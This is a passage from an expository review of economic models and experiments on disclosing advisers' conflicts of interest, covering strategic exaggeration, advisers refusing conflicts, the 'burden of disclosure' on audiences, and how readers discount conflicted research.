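Crawford and Sobel's economic model describes how strategic advisers behave when nobody can check what they say. In a standard version, the adviser wants the audience's estimate to be too high by a fixed amount and faces no penalty for lying. Each side correctly predicts what the other will do.

Suppose a house could be worth anything from $100,000 to $200,000, with every value equally likely, and the adviser wants the buyer to overestimate it by $10,000. If the buyer believed every number, an adviser who knew the house was worth $150,000 would say $160,000. A buyer who expected this would subtract $10,000, so the adviser would say $170,000. This strategic exaggeration would continue until exact numbers meant nothing.

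Vaguer advice can be credible. Suppose the adviser says only "low" or "high", and the buyer takes "low" to mean less than $130,000 and "high" to mean more. The buyer's best guesses are then the midpoints of the two ranges, $115,000 and $165,000. An adviser whose house is worth exactly $130,000 would like the buyer to guess $140,000, which is $25,000 from either guess, so the adviser has no preference between the two words. If the house is worth less, the adviser prefers "low", because $115,000 is then closer to the guess the adviser wants. If it is worth more, the adviser prefers "high". Neither side can gain by doing anything else, so the buyer can believe the advice.

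If the range of values has width 1 and the adviser wants an overestimate of b, the dividing line lies at

½ − 2b

from the bottom of the range. In the example b is 0.1, so the line is at 0.3, or $130,000. When b reaches 0.25, the line falls to the bottom of the range. The adviser would call every house "high", and the advice would be useless. A smaller conflict allows more detail. If the adviser wanted an overestimate of only $2,000, the two of them could use as many as five categories.

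The conflict makes the advice less precise but does not make the buyer overestimate on average, since houses that the adviser calls "high" are worth $165,000 on average. In the $10,000 case, the buyer's typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is about $17,600, compared with $28,900 without advice.

Real audiences did worse than the model's audience in the coin and house experiments, where they discounted the advice too little. We also can't use the model to explain why disclosure led advisers to give higher numbers. In the model, words and numbers mean whatever both sides understand them to mean, so an adviser could say "$1 million" for every expensive house without fooling anyone. Exaggeration helps advisers only if some of the audience takes the numbers at least partly at face value, or if advisers think they do.

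### When revealing the bias makes advice less useful

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the audience already knows the adviser's bias. Li and Madarász (2008), in *When mandatory disclosure hurts*, compare that situation with one in which only the adviser knows it. They find that the adviser and the audience are often both better off without disclosure. Hiding the bias lets more biased advisers communicate more precisely, and it can do the same for less biased ones if different advisers lean in opposite directions.

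An invented case with the same range of house prices shows how this can happen. Half of all advisers want the buyer's estimate to be $30,000 too high, and the other half want it to be $30,000 too low. Disclosure would reveal which kind of adviser the buyer has. Either bias is more than a quarter of the range, so the advice would become useless. The buyer would always guess $150,000, with a typical error of $28,900.

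Without disclosure, the advice still contains some information. Advisers who want a high estimate say "high" for any house worth more than $120,000, and advisers who want a low estimate say it only for houses worth more than $180,000. Across both groups, houses called "high" are worth $166,000 on average and those called "low" are worth $134,000. A buyer who guesses those figures is typically off by about $24,000. The advisers also get estimates closer to the ones they want.

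Now suppose the buyer learns that this adviser wants a high estimate. "High" then suggests a house worth between $120,000 and $200,000, so the buyer guesses $160,000, and for "low" the buyer guesses $110,000. Because both guesses have fallen, the adviser starts saying "high" for every house worth more than $105,000. The buyer allows for this by lowering the guesses to $152,500 and $102,500, and the adviser then says "high" for every house. The adviser has exaggerated more to offset each discount, until the buyer learns nothing from the advice. This harms the buyer even though the buyer reasons perfectly.

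The argument makes the strong assumptions that advisers will lie whenever it benefits them, that nobody can check their claims, and that the audience knows how common each kind of bias is. My invented case also needs advisers with opposite biases, which is unusual for the conflicts that disclosure rules target. Everyone can guess which way a fee for recruiting patients pushes a doctor, or which rating a bond issuer wants. When all the conflicted advisers are biased in the same direction, hiding the conflict also has a downside for the audience, who can no longer identify an adviser without a conflict and trust what that adviser says.

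Disclosure can also reduce what an audience learns when advisers stay silent, according to *Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest* (2022). An audience that knows an adviser wants a high estimate will take silence as a sign of bad news and guess low. If the adviser was silent only because they had no information, that guess is worse than the neutral one the audience would have made without disclosure. In this model, disclosure can hurt the audience when the adviser's bias is small.

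Chung and Harbaugh reach a conclusion more favorable to disclosure, using a model and an experiment in which experts recommend an action. In their model, biased experts lie more when the audience is unsure whether they are biased. This uncertainty also distorts the advice of unbiased experts, who push the opposite action from the one biased experts favor in order to be more persuasive. Revealing experts' incentives can therefore improve communication, although it does not guarantee unbiased advice. Most people in the experiment were also somewhat reluctant to lie, so a purely strategic account, in which experts lie whenever they gain from it, describes them poorly.

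## When does disclosure make advisers more honest?

Disclosure does most to make advisers honest when they can refuse the conflict of interest. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) gave advisers that choice in two experiments. When advisers knew they would have to disclose the conflict, many more turned it down, and the average bias in their advice fell by more than half. Professional norms and penalties for bad advice may also make disclosure more effective, though there is less evidence for both. Studies of reputation have found opposing effects.

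### Advisers who can refuse

Sah and Loewenstein showed each adviser a grid of 900 dots, some filled and some clear, and told them how many were filled. The adviser then sent a number to an estimator, who had seen only nine of the dots but knew that the adviser had the right answer. Estimators earned $5 if they guessed within 10 of the true number. Because the advisers knew the truth, the bias in their advice is how much they overstated it.

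In the first experiment, 97 advisers from Pittsburgh had no way to avoid the conflict. They earned $5 if the estimator guessed too high and $10 if the guess was at least 100 dots too high. Disclosure made their advice more biased, as it had with jars of coins. Advisers overstated the number of dots by an average of 29 without disclosure and 92 with it. Estimators said they trusted the advice less when they knew about the conflict, but they did not lower their guesses accordingly. With disclosure, their average guess was 100 dots too high, slightly above the average advice.

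In the second experiment, 101 new advisers could either refuse the conflict and earn $5 if the estimator was accurate, or accept it and earn $10 if the estimator guessed at least 100 too high. The third experiment offered the same choice to 248 alumni of an American university. It also added a voluntary disclosure condition, in which advisers decided whether to tell the estimator which kind of pay they had chosen.

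| Condition | Advisers who refused the conflict | Average bias, all advisers | Average bias, advisers who accepted | Estimators within 10 dots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second experiment, no disclosure | 37% | 62 | 99 | 14% |
| Second experiment, mandatory disclosure | 67% | 8 | 52 | 35% |
| Third experiment, no disclosure | 61% | 57 | 144 | 30% |
| Third experiment, mandatory disclosure | 84% | 23 | 146 | 51% |
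| Third experiment, voluntary disclosure | 76% | 32 | 136 | 52% |

Chance would rarely produce such large differences in refusals between mandatory disclosure and no disclosure (p = 0.002 in the second experiment and 0.001 in the third). Estimators also earned more with mandatory disclosure than with no disclosure ($1.73 versus $0.71 in the second experiment and $2.53 versus $1.49 in the third).

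In the third experiment, disclosure improved advice only by leading more advisers to refuse the conflict of interest. Advisers who accepted it overstated the number of dots by about 140 whether or not they had to disclose it, while those who refused were accurate to within a dot on average. Mandatory disclosure cut the average bias from 57 dots to 23 because the share of advisers who accepted the conflict fell from 39% to 16%.

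The average of 8 dots in the second experiment makes disclosure look more effective than it was. Advisers who refused the conflict gave numbers 14 dots too low on average, for no obvious reason, and this offset much of the overstatement by those who accepted.

Sah and Loewenstein suggest that moral licensing may not arise when advisers choose to accept a conflict of interest, since someone who could have refused the money can hardly feel excused by disclosing the conflict. Their figures fit this idea but can't confirm it, because disclosure changed which kinds of advisers accepted the conflict, so those who accepted with disclosure aren't directly comparable to those who accepted without it.

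Advisers refused the conflict of interest partly for ethical reasons and partly for financial ones. Two research assistants who did not know the hypotheses sorted the advisers' explanations into these two categories. In the second experiment, 74% of those who refused gave purely ethical reasons. Refusing tended to cost them money, since they earned $1.79 on average, while advisers who accepted the conflict earned $3.33.

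In the third experiment, 56% of the advisers who refused the conflict gave purely ethical reasons. The share who mentioned money was 20% without disclosure, 44% with mandatory disclosure and 60% with voluntary disclosure. Disclosure gave advisers a financial reason to refuse, because an adviser who could show there was no conflict had a better chance of persuading the estimator and earning the $5. Without disclosure, advisers who accepted the conflict earned much more than those who refused it ($5.52 against $2.11). With either kind of disclosure, the difference was not statistically significant.

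Voluntary disclosure did almost as well as mandatory disclosure in this experiment. All 65 advisers who refused the conflict chose to say so. Economic theory predicts that an audience will then treat silence from the others as an admission of a conflict. Of the 20 advisers who accepted the conflict, 11 disclosed it. Estimators gave advisers who stayed silent an average of 2.6 out of 5 for trust, compared with 3.8 for those who disclosed.

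But the experimenters told estimators whenever an adviser had chosen not to disclose. Outside the experiment, people may not notice. Sah and Loewenstein cite research showing that films studios don't screen for critics before release earn more at the box office than films with bad reviews. Some filmgoers evidently don't ask why there are no reviews. Voluntary disclosure may therefore need something like a standard form, on which a blank answer is easy to see.

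The size of the conflict could matter too. Sah and Loewenstein argue that the pressure disclosure puts on advisers rises with the temptation, since a doctor gains little from a free pen and loses little by admitting to it, while a free holiday is more tempting but also more embarrassing to disclose. Their experiments do not test this, because every adviser who could refuse was offered the same $10. Refusing was also fairly cheap, because an adviser who refused could still earn $5 for accurate advice, while a doctor who turns down a recruitment fee may get nothing in its place.

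### Payments that do not require a lie

Advisers who take money from an interested party don't always give bad advice. In 2013 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, an American regulator, consulted the public on new limits for silica dust, which causes serious lung disease. It asked people who submitted scientific evidence to disclose their funding, and several senators protested that this would bias the agency's judgement. *An offer you can refuse* (Kartal and Tremewan, 2018) recounts the dispute and presents a model in which disclosure works because of prejudice against funded advice.

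In the model, a decision-maker must choose policy A or policy B, and an adviser knows which is correct. Both gain from a correct decision, but a third party will pay the adviser to recommend B. The adviser can take the money and still tell the truth if B is correct, but has to lie to get it if A is correct.

With disclosure, the model has two main stable patterns of behavior. In the first, advisers always take the money and recommend B, so decision-makers learn nothing from them. In the second, decision-makers disbelieve any adviser who took the money and choose A, so advisers refuse the money even when B is correct, and all the advice is honest. Without disclosure, decision-makers cannot tell who took the money, and the model predicts only the first pattern under the payoffs that Kartal and Tremewan chose for their experiment.

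But when real participants acted as advisers, many refused the payment and told the truth even without disclosure, apparently because they disliked lying. More did so when disclosure was mandatory. Mandatory disclosure also made decisions more accurate when A was the correct policy, which is when the money tempted advisers to lie, but it did not change accuracy when B was correct. The evidence that voluntary disclosure helped was weaker, unlike in the experiment with dots. Kartal and Tremewan found no sign of moral licensing.

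The benefit of disclosure shrank as the experiment went on. A sizable minority of decision-makers distrusted advisers who had taken the money, but most did not, and many advisers learned that they could take it without losing their influence. This is a reason to be cautious about Sah and Loewenstein's results, because their advisers gave advice only once and could not learn how estimators would react. If doctors discover that patients rarely object to a disclosed fee, fewer doctors may refuse it.

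### Reminders of professional duty

Advisers who cannot refuse a conflict may still belong to a profession with a strong sense of duty to clients. *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (Sah, 2019) reports a series of experiments in which advisers had real money at stake. Disclosure reduced bias when advisers saw the norm of their setting as "clients first" and increased it when they saw the norm as "self-interests first".

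Sah's explanation is that disclosure reminds advisers of the norms of their role. A doctor may think of the duty to patients, but a salesperson who reveals a commission may think of how salespeople usually behave and push harder. On this account, the same disclosure can lead to either moral licensing or restraint.

The explanation could also account for some of the disagreement between experiments, since the advisers in the coin and house experiments had no professional duty to be reminded of.

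*Policy solutions to conflicts of interest* (2017) recommends identifying and changing professional norms when a conflict can't be eliminated. But Sah notes in *Deep Professionalism* (2024) that a strong professional identity can backfire, since research links a high sense of professionalism to more unethical behavior. Doctors who trust in their own integrity, as Sah and colleagues did early in their careers, may see no need to check their judgement.

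### Penalties for bad advice

Church and Kuang (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, tested whether disclosure works better when the audience can punish a bad adviser. They paired 202 students as advisers and investors. The investor had to predict a hidden value between 1 and 100. The adviser knew it was between 26 and 50, so the best honest guess was 38. The true value was 32.

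Investors started with $10 and decided how much of it to stake on their prediction. The stake doubled if the prediction was within 10 points of the true value and halved otherwise. The adviser received $10 plus a bonus of four cents for every point of the investor's prediction, but no bonus if the investor staked nothing.

In two of the four conditions, investors could also decide in advance to penalise bad advice. If the stake then lost money and the advice was more than 10 away from the true value, the adviser lost $2.50. An investor who chose this option paid $1 whenever the stake lost money, and gained nothing financially from the penalty.

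| Condition | Average bias | Investor's average error | Investor's average earnings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No disclosure, no penalty | 20 | 22 | $9.30 |
| No disclosure, penalty available | 20 | 23 | $10.20 |
| Disclosure, no penalty | 15 | 22 | $11.20 |
| Disclosure, penalty available | 10 | 14 | $13.40 |

Bias here is the distance between the advice and 38. It was lowest with both disclosure and the penalty, and significantly lower than in the other three conditions together (p = 0.04). Investors' predictions were also significantly more accurate in that condition because the advice was better, although investors did no more to correct it.

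This experiment is weaker evidence that disclosure needs a penalty to work. Disclosure reduced the average bias by 5 points without a penalty and by 10 points with one. With only 21 to 31 advisers in each condition, the experiment was too small to show reliably whether those two reductions differ. Neither reduction is convincing alone, since the smaller has a p-value of 0.22 and a simple test on the published averages gives about 0.10 for the larger.

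Disclosure without a penalty did not make advisers more biased, as it had in the coin experiment. Church and Kuang think this is because investors could refuse to stake anything. An adviser who looked greedy could therefore lose the whole bonus. Of the investors who knew about the conflict but had no penalty to use, 22% staked nothing, compared with none of those who had neither disclosure nor a penalty.

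The penalty posed little financial risk to advisers. An adviser who persuaded an investor to predict 100 instead of 38 gained $2.48, almost exactly the size of the fine. But only 15% of investors who received disclosure chose the penalty option, so the expected fine for lying was less than 40 cents. Advisers must have overestimated the risk or disliked being punished for reasons beyond the money.

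Without disclosure, more investors chose the penalty option (29%, though the difference could be due to chance), but its availability did not reduce bias. When the conflict was disclosed, advisers seem to have limited their bias because they expected investors to be suspicious. Each adviser gave advice only once, so this restraint might have faded with experience, as it did in Kartal and Tremewan's experiment.

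### Experience and reputation

In an experiment by Koch and Schmidt, *Disclosing conflicts of interest* (2010), participants gave numerical advice over repeated rounds and earned more when the audience overestimated. Disclosure at first made the advice more biased, as in the coin experiment, but this effect shrank or even reversed as advisers gained experience and could form reputations. In an earlier version about auditors, *Disclosing conflict of interest* (2006), they suggested that the increase in bias might be due to participants' inexperience and matter less in auditing, where the main actors are experienced.

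Koch and Schmidt also found that leaving the conflict undisclosed could help advisers build reputations. This may be because an audience that knows about the conflict attributes even honest high numbers to greed, making it harder for an honest adviser to stand out.

Deck and Tracy's experiment with star ratings also suggests that disclosure and reputation can work against each other. When the conflict of interest was disclosed, advisers favored, by 52 cents, the jar that paid them, but they did not favor it without disclosure. Deck and Tracy conclude that competition and reputation may be better remedies than disclosure.

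That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. Clients rated advisers in both conditions, so there were no unrated advisers to compare them with. The ratings may have kept advisers honest when the conflict was undisclosed, or the 50-cent bonus may have been too small to tempt them.

Deck and Tracy's figures also suggest that advisers gained little, if anything, from a bias of 52 cents. It made a client about 4 percentage points more likely to choose the jar that paid the adviser, which was worth 2 cents to the adviser. Clients lowered their ratings by up to about a quarter of a star for each dollar of error, so a steady bias of that size could cost an adviser as much as 3 cents per client in lost fees. Deck and Tracy acknowledge that advisers earned most of their money by attracting clients. Ratings might not restrain an adviser whose commission was much larger than the basic fee.

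The two experiments on reputation may have had different results because their audiences got different feedback. Koch and Schmidt's audience often learned from feedback that an adviser had lied. In the contest for star ratings, clients' information about the jar they had not chosen could be off by as much as $2, too imprecise to reveal a bias of 52 cents. Reputation seems more likely to make disclosure useful when the audience can later check the advice, although the experiments also differ in other ways.

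Disclosure had no effect on deception in Ismayilov and Potters' experiment. Advisers expected decision-makers to react little to it, and they were right, since decision-makers mistrusted them just as often without disclosure. This fits the evidence from refusals and penalties. When advisers expect the audience not to act on a disclosure, only their conscience restrains them from deceiving it.

### Lies that nobody can prove

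In a 2020 reply to the favorable experiments, Cain and Banker mainly object that disclosure works best in laboratories where it is "unrealistically clear" that the adviser is lying on purpose. They think real advisers are mostly sincere, and that the rest can plausibly deny lying. They compare being told that your doctor lies to you with being told that your doctor might be biased. The first warning is much more damaging, so an adviser would do more to avoid it.

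They raise this objection to three of the studies above. Koch and Schmidt gave advisers a narrow range that contained the true value, and many advisers suggested numbers outside it. When the audience saw the range afterwards, they could tell that the adviser had lied, and they knew the motive from the disclosed conflict. Patients rarely get such clear feedback about a doctor.

The objection also applies strongly to Church and Kuang's experiment, where the experimenters automatically fined an adviser for bad advice if the investor had chosen the penalty and lost money. A patient who sued a doctor would have to show that the treatment was a bad choice when the doctor recommended it, not just that it turned out badly. Church and Kuang concede that uncertain penalties would be less of a threat.

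Cain and Banker's third target is Sah's work on norms. In some of those experiments, the medical advisers knew that option A was clearly better for the audience than option B, so they had no excuse for recommending B, while the financial advisers did. Cain and Banker point out that this difference, rather than the medical setting, might explain why disclosure reduced bias among the medical advisers. In other versions, Sah removed the excuse from both groups, and disclosure still reduced lying where medical norms applied. Cain and Banker accept that result but consider it evidence only about deliberate lies.

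They do not discuss the experiments in which advisers could refuse the conflict, and their objection has less force there. Advisers refuse before giving any advice, so refusal protects the audience even if nobody could ever prove a lie. It also protects against unintended bias, because an adviser who has turned down the money has no stake left to distort their judgement.

Still, those experiments may overstate how many real advisers would refuse such payments. Anyone who accepted the $10 offer in Sah and Loewenstein's game knew they could earn it only if someone else guessed badly wrong. Accepting it was close to deciding to lie, which is why many people refused. A doctor who sincerely believes a fee won't influence them has less reason to feel guilty about taking it, and might refuse only to avoid looking bad.

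Sah and Loewenstein's first experiment also shows that disclosure can fail even when biased advice requires a deliberate lie. The advisers knew the exact number of dots, and the estimators knew this, yet disclosure made the advice more biased. Nobody could confront or punish the advisers afterwards. The favorable results that Cain and Banker criticise may therefore depend more on whether advisers can be confronted or punished than on whether they lie deliberately.

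Some advisers' errors can be discovered later. Investors can compare a rating agency's opinions with later defaults, and a company may have to correct accounts that its auditor approved. One bad rating proves little, but a long record of errors that benefit the adviser financially is harder to explain away. Penalties and reputation are therefore more likely to encourage honesty among rating agencies and auditors than among doctors, whose patients each see one case and rarely learn what another treatment would have done.

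The table below sets out how disclosure affected bias under each condition.

| Condition | Effect of disclosure on bias | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advisers cannot refuse the conflict and face no consequences | Bias rises | Coin and house experiments; Sah and Loewenstein's first experiment |
| Advisers expect little reaction from the audience | No change | Ismayilov and Potters |
| Advisers can refuse, and disclosure is mandatory | Bias falls, though the benefit may fade | Sah and Loewenstein; Kartal and Tremewan |
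| Advisers can refuse, and disclosure is voluntary | Bias probably falls | Sah and Loewenstein; weaker support from Kartal and Tremewan |
| Advisers see the norm as "clients first" | Bias falls, at least for deliberate lies | Sah |
| Advisers see the norm as "self-interests first" | Bias rises | Sah |
| The audience can walk away but cannot punish | No significant change | Church and Kuang |
| The audience can impose a certain penalty | Bias probably falls | Church and Kuang |
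| Advisers gain experience, and feedback exposes lies | The initial rise shrinks or reverses | Koch and Schmidt |
| Advisers compete on ratings, and small biases are hard to detect | Bias may rise slightly | Deck and Tracy |

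## Do audiences correct for a disclosed conflict?

Audiences usually react to a disclosed conflict of interest, but they seldom discount the advice by the right amount. In some experiments, people trusted a conflicted adviser less but followed the advice more. In others, they took the disclosure as a sign of expertise, ignored it, or rejected advice that was good for them.

### Why correcting is hard

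The audience normally learns from a disclosure which way the advice may be biased, but not by how much. If the arthritis doctor would have recommended the trial just as warmly without the fee, any discount of the recommendation would be a mistake.

Knowing the amount of money helps only a little, because nobody has a formula for how much bias a given payment causes. Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025), in *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, asked economists and members of the American public how various conflicts would change their trust in a research paper. Trust fell by an average of 37% if the author had taken a $10,000 consulting fee from an interested company, and by 44% if the fee was $1 million. Such a small difference could be sensible if money mostly biases researchers without their noticing, but it leaves readers with little idea of how much to discount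 a paper's findings.

Advice that comes as a number can also influence people through what psychologists call anchoring, the tendency to start from a figure one has heard and adjust too little. Suppose a buyer hears that a house is worth 116, knows the figure is too high, and lowers it until it seems believable, stopping at 108. Without the advice, the same buyer might have said 100. Anchoring can affect even people who are trying to disregard the advice, as Sah and Feiler (2020) note in *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice*. It may be one reason the coin-jar estimators discounted too little.

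People also make exceptions for advisers they know. Many patients accept that gifts from drug companies might influence doctors in general, but few can imagine their own doctor being influenced, according to a 1998 survey cited in *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013). The paper adds that people often discount advice erratically, and some correct far too much.

### Trusting the advice less and following it more

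Sah, Loewenstein and Cain ran six experiments with the die-roll lotteries mentioned earlier. The first involved 240 members of the public in Pittsburgh, in pairs of one adviser and one chooser. The chooser picked lottery A or B, rolled a die and won the prize for that number. In a pilot test, 98% of people preferred lottery A. Choosers could see both lists of prizes, so they could recognise bad advice.

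The conflicted advisers gained only if the chooser took lottery B. Some had to disclose this on the advice form, including the words "it is in my interest that you choose die B". Others were told not to mention it. The chooser then read the form and marked a choice while the adviser watched.

When a conflicted adviser recommended lottery B, 81% of choosers took it if the conflict was disclosed, compared with 53% if it was not (p = 0.01), even though disclosure lowered their trust. Choosers who were told of the conflict gave an average rating of 2.86 out of 5 for whether the adviser had put their interests first, compared with 3.35 among those who were not told. They were also less pleased with their choice and felt more uncomfortable about turning the recommendation down.

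Sah and colleagues attribute this burden of disclosure to a "panhandler effect", in which the adviser states a financial interest and the chooser hears a request for a favour, which is hard to refuse face to face. *Insinuation Anxiety*, a later paper by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, describes a second source of pressure, the chooser's worry that rejecting the advice would imply that the adviser is biased. This worry arose whether the disclosure was voluntary or required by law, and whether the conflict was large or small.

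The burden did not shrink when more money was at stake, in a later experiment where the prizes in lottery A were worth about two and a half times as much. It also did not shrink when the adviser knew more than the chooser, in another later experiment where each lottery included a mystery prize that only the adviser knew about.

| Experiment | Took lottery B as advised, no disclosure | Took lottery B as advised, adviser disclosed |
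| --- | --- | --- |
| Original prizes | 53% | 81% |
| More valuable prizes | 36% | 82% |
| Adviser has extra knowledge | 64% | 87% |

The pattern also appeared outside the game. Sah describes an experiment on a ferry from Long Island to Connecticut, where a man offered more than 250 passengers $5 to fill in a short survey. Afterwards they could keep the $5 or swap it for a lottery that paid between nothing and $10, with an average payout below $5. When the man gave no advice, 8% chose the lottery, and 20% did when he recommended it. When he added that he would get a bonus if they chose it, 42% did, although passengers trusted him less.

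Some of these people may have chosen lottery B out of kindness. Only choosers who were told of the conflict knew that B would win the adviser a prize, and giving up a few dollars so that a stranger gets a prize is not a mistake. Sah and colleagues reply that these choosers liked their advisers slightly less and reported no special pleasure in helping them. They also tested the explanation by changing how choosers learned of the conflict and where they decided, neither of which should affect generosity much.

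| How the chooser learned of the conflict and decided | Took lottery B as advised | Same experiment, adviser disclosed and watched |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From a third party | 52% | 84% |
| From a third party, and the adviser knew this | 72% | 92% |
| From a third party, and the adviser did not know | 47% | 92% |
| From the adviser, but decided after the adviser left | 59% | 88% |
| From the adviser, decided in front of them, then reconsidered in private | 50% | 88% |

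Choosers in all these groups could help the adviser equally, so social pressure must explain much of the difference. Trust was about the same whether the adviser or a third party disclosed the conflict, which suggests that people trusted the adviser less because of the information but felt pressure to comply because of the personal encounter.

Pressure does not explain everything, though. Even among choosers who decided in private, 59% took lottery B after the adviser disclosed the conflict, compared with 15% without disclosure. The adviser would still learn their choice days later from whether a $5 voucher arrived, so some pressure may have remained. It seems just as likely that some choosers were happy to let the adviser have the $5. A patient deciding on a treatment would have to give up much more to do the doctor a favour.

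The remedies also achieved less than the fall from 80% or 90% implies, because they mostly undid harm that personal disclosure had caused. After a third party's warning, 52% of people followed bad advice, almost the same as the 53% who did so without any warning in the original experiment, although the two groups took part separately and lottery B was slightly less attractive in the later experiment. In the comparison that let choosers reconsider, 50% ended up with lottery B after disclosure and 28% without it, a gap that could be due to chance. Whenever Sah and colleagues compared disclosure with silence, disclosure did not make people less likely to follow bad advice.

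The Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital, later tried these remedies on real patients. It posted a letter to patients before their appointments if their doctor had financial ties to industry worth $20,000 or more. The letter came from the hospital, and patients could think about it at home without the doctor present. Sah, who worked on the trial, reports that it randomly assigned just over 1,900 patients to receive this letter or an ordinary appointment letter. When surveyed afterwards, 57% of those who got the disclosure were aware of their doctor's conflict. But the disclosure group trusted their doctors no less than the other group did, and they did not miss or cancel more appointments. Only 6% of those who remembered the letter said it had affected their opinion of the doctor.

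Sah thinks these patients were protecting their trust in a doctor they could not easily replace. They may instead have judged correctly that the payments did not affect their care. The trial measured trust and attendance, not the quality of the doctors' recommendations, so its results are consistent with both explanations. Either way, it shows that people can receive a clear warning, free of social pressure, and still apply no detectable discount.

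### Disclosure as a sign of expertise

In other settings, a disclosure can make an adviser more persuasive. Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*, showed young adults a post from a real blog, The College Prepster, about making a small apartment look bigger. In the post, the blogger praised an apartment-search website. Some participants also saw a line in large bold type saying that the website had paid her for the review. These participants were more likely than the others to say they would click on the link, share the post and take her advice. They also rated her expertise more highly, perhaps because a company had thought her worth paying.

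Fewer than half of those who saw the disclosure could recall it afterwards. Sah and colleagues think it influenced the rest without much conscious thought. In a further experiment, they asked some participants to write down their thoughts about the disclosure. These participants noticed the possible bias and found the post less persuasive than other readers of the disclosure did, but they were often still at least as persuaded as people who had seen no disclosure.

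This could explain why disclosure lowered trust in the lotteries but raised it on the blog. People choosing in the lotteries had little to read besides the prizes and the adviser's statement. Blog readers were looking at decorating tips, and the sponsorship was one detail among many.

Sah and two other colleagues found something similar in medicine. They studied recordings of more than 250 consultations in which surgeons told men that they had localised prostate cancer, for which surgery and radiation are both reasonable treatments. Some surgeons volunteered that, as surgeons, they were biased towards surgery. Six months later, 71% of their patients had chosen surgery, compared with 26% of the other surgeons' patients. The gap was much smaller in a randomised experiment in which about 450 men watched an actor play the surgeon. In that experiment, 74% chose surgery with the disclosure and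 65% without it.

The randomised result is the better guide to what disclosure does, since surgeons who admit to a bias may differ from their colleagues in other ways, such as how strongly they recommend surgery. Even the smaller gap is hard to interpret, because the actor's disclosure included the words "I'm a surgeon so I know more about surgery than radiation". This explicit claim to expertise may have impressed patients more than the admission of bias did. A doctor who mentions a recruitment fee makes no such claim, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about financial conflicts.

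### Do expert readers do better?

Journal reviewers have the training to spot biased research, and their job is to look for it. *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) tested whether disclosure helps them. Over three and a half years, 838 reviewers assessed 1,480 manuscripts for the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. The researchers randomly chose which reviewers saw the authors' full conflict of interest declarations.

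Disclosure had no detectable effect on reviewers' ratings. On a scale from 1 to 5, reviewers gave manuscripts an average of 2.74 for overall quality when they saw the declarations and 2.70 when they did not. When the authors had a conflict, the averages were 2.96 with the declarations and 2.85 without, so reviewers who knew about the conflict gave, if anything, slightly higher ratings. None of the seven other quality ratings changed significantly.

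The reviewers had said that conflicts were important and that they could correct for them. When John and colleagues asked them to score the same manuscript again as if they had been in the other group, the average score moved from 2.69 to 2.67. The reviewers evidently did not make the correction they believed they could make, even hypothetically.

Doctors reacted quite differently in a trial by Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012), *A randomized study of how physicians interpret research funding disclosures*. The researchers gave 269 American specialists in internal medicine short summaries of trials of three invented drugs. The summaries varied in how rigorous the trial was and in whether they named a drug company, the National Institutes of Health (NIH, a government agency) or no one as the funder.

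Doctors recognised the more rigorous trials, but at every level of rigour they considered industry-funded trials less rigorous, had less confidence in the results and were less willing to prescribe the drug. According to Barrios and colleagues, doctors were half as willing to prescribe a drug after an industry-funded trial as after one funded by the NIH. The researchers worried that even large, well-designed trials lost credibility, according to the Petrie-Flom Center (2012), a health-law centre at Harvard.

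The two groups may have differed because they were judging different things. Magnus Løberg, quoted in the Norwegian medical journal *Tidsskriftet* (2020), suggests that reviewers judge quality by whether the authors did the work correctly, and that knowing about a conflict may affect credibility instead. This can explain only part of the difference, because Kesselheim's doctors also lowered their ratings of the trials' rigour.

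Reviewers may also not have known how to use the information. *Conflict of Interest Statements Don't Affect Peer Review* (2019), a news item from the University of California, San Francisco, attributes the result to a lack of clear guidelines on how conflicts should affect a review. Reviewers also had a whole manuscript on which to base their scores, whereas Kesselheim's doctors had only a summary, in which the funding was one of the few things that varied.

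The doctors also knew that the trials were invented and that the study was about funding disclosure, according to *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), a blog post from NEJM, which published the study. Knowing this may have made them more suspicious than they would be when reading a journal at work.

Two similar experiments make this last explanation more plausible. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* (2019), Dutch psychiatrists read about a trial of a fictitious antipsychotic drug. Disclosing industry funding did not change how credible or clinically relevant they found the trial, though they said they were wary of drug companies. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* (2014) found no evidence that disclosure had a large effect on general practitioners' confidence in a trial's conclusions. The sceptical American doctors therefore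 look like an exception, though the study of general practitioners could have missed a modest effect.

### How much do readers say they discount?

To measure readers' distrust, Barrios and colleagues surveyed 1,500 American adults and two groups of academic economists, one of leading researchers and one of the wider profession. Each person read about nine studies and rated how much they believed each finding. They then learned of a possible conflict and said how this changed their trust, on a seven-point scale from complete distrust to complete trust.

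Barrios and colleagues converted those answers into percentages by counting "completely" distrusting the result as a 100% fall in trust, "seriously" as 50% and "somewhat" as 20%. The average fall was 28%. For the economics studies they report a fall of about 30%, with 34% among the public, 29% among ordinary economists and 25% among leading ones.

The size of the fall depends heavily on how the phrases are converted into percentages. When Barrios and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4 Omni to convert the same phrases, it gave 75% for "seriously" and 50% for "somewhat". The researchers used lower values to be cautious. The ranking of conflicts is therefore more reliable than the 28% figure.

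They also estimate that a conflicted paper is worth 39% less than an identical paper without a conflict. They derive this figure from a model in which readers already suspect some papers of having conflicts, and so initially trust a paper less than they would if they knew it had none. The fall in trust that readers report on learning of a conflict therefore understates the full difference.

Suppose a reader would give an unconflicted paper a trust score of 100 and a conflicted one 61. If the reader expects 39% of papers to have conflicts, the initial score for an unknown paper is

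0.61 × 100 + 0.39 × 61 ≈ 85

On learning that the paper has a conflict, the reader drops from 85 to 61. That is a fall of 28%, although the conflicted paper is worth 39% less than the unconflicted one. The general formula is

loss of value = r / (1 − λ(1 − r))

where r is the fall in trust and λ is the share of papers that readers expect to have conflicts.

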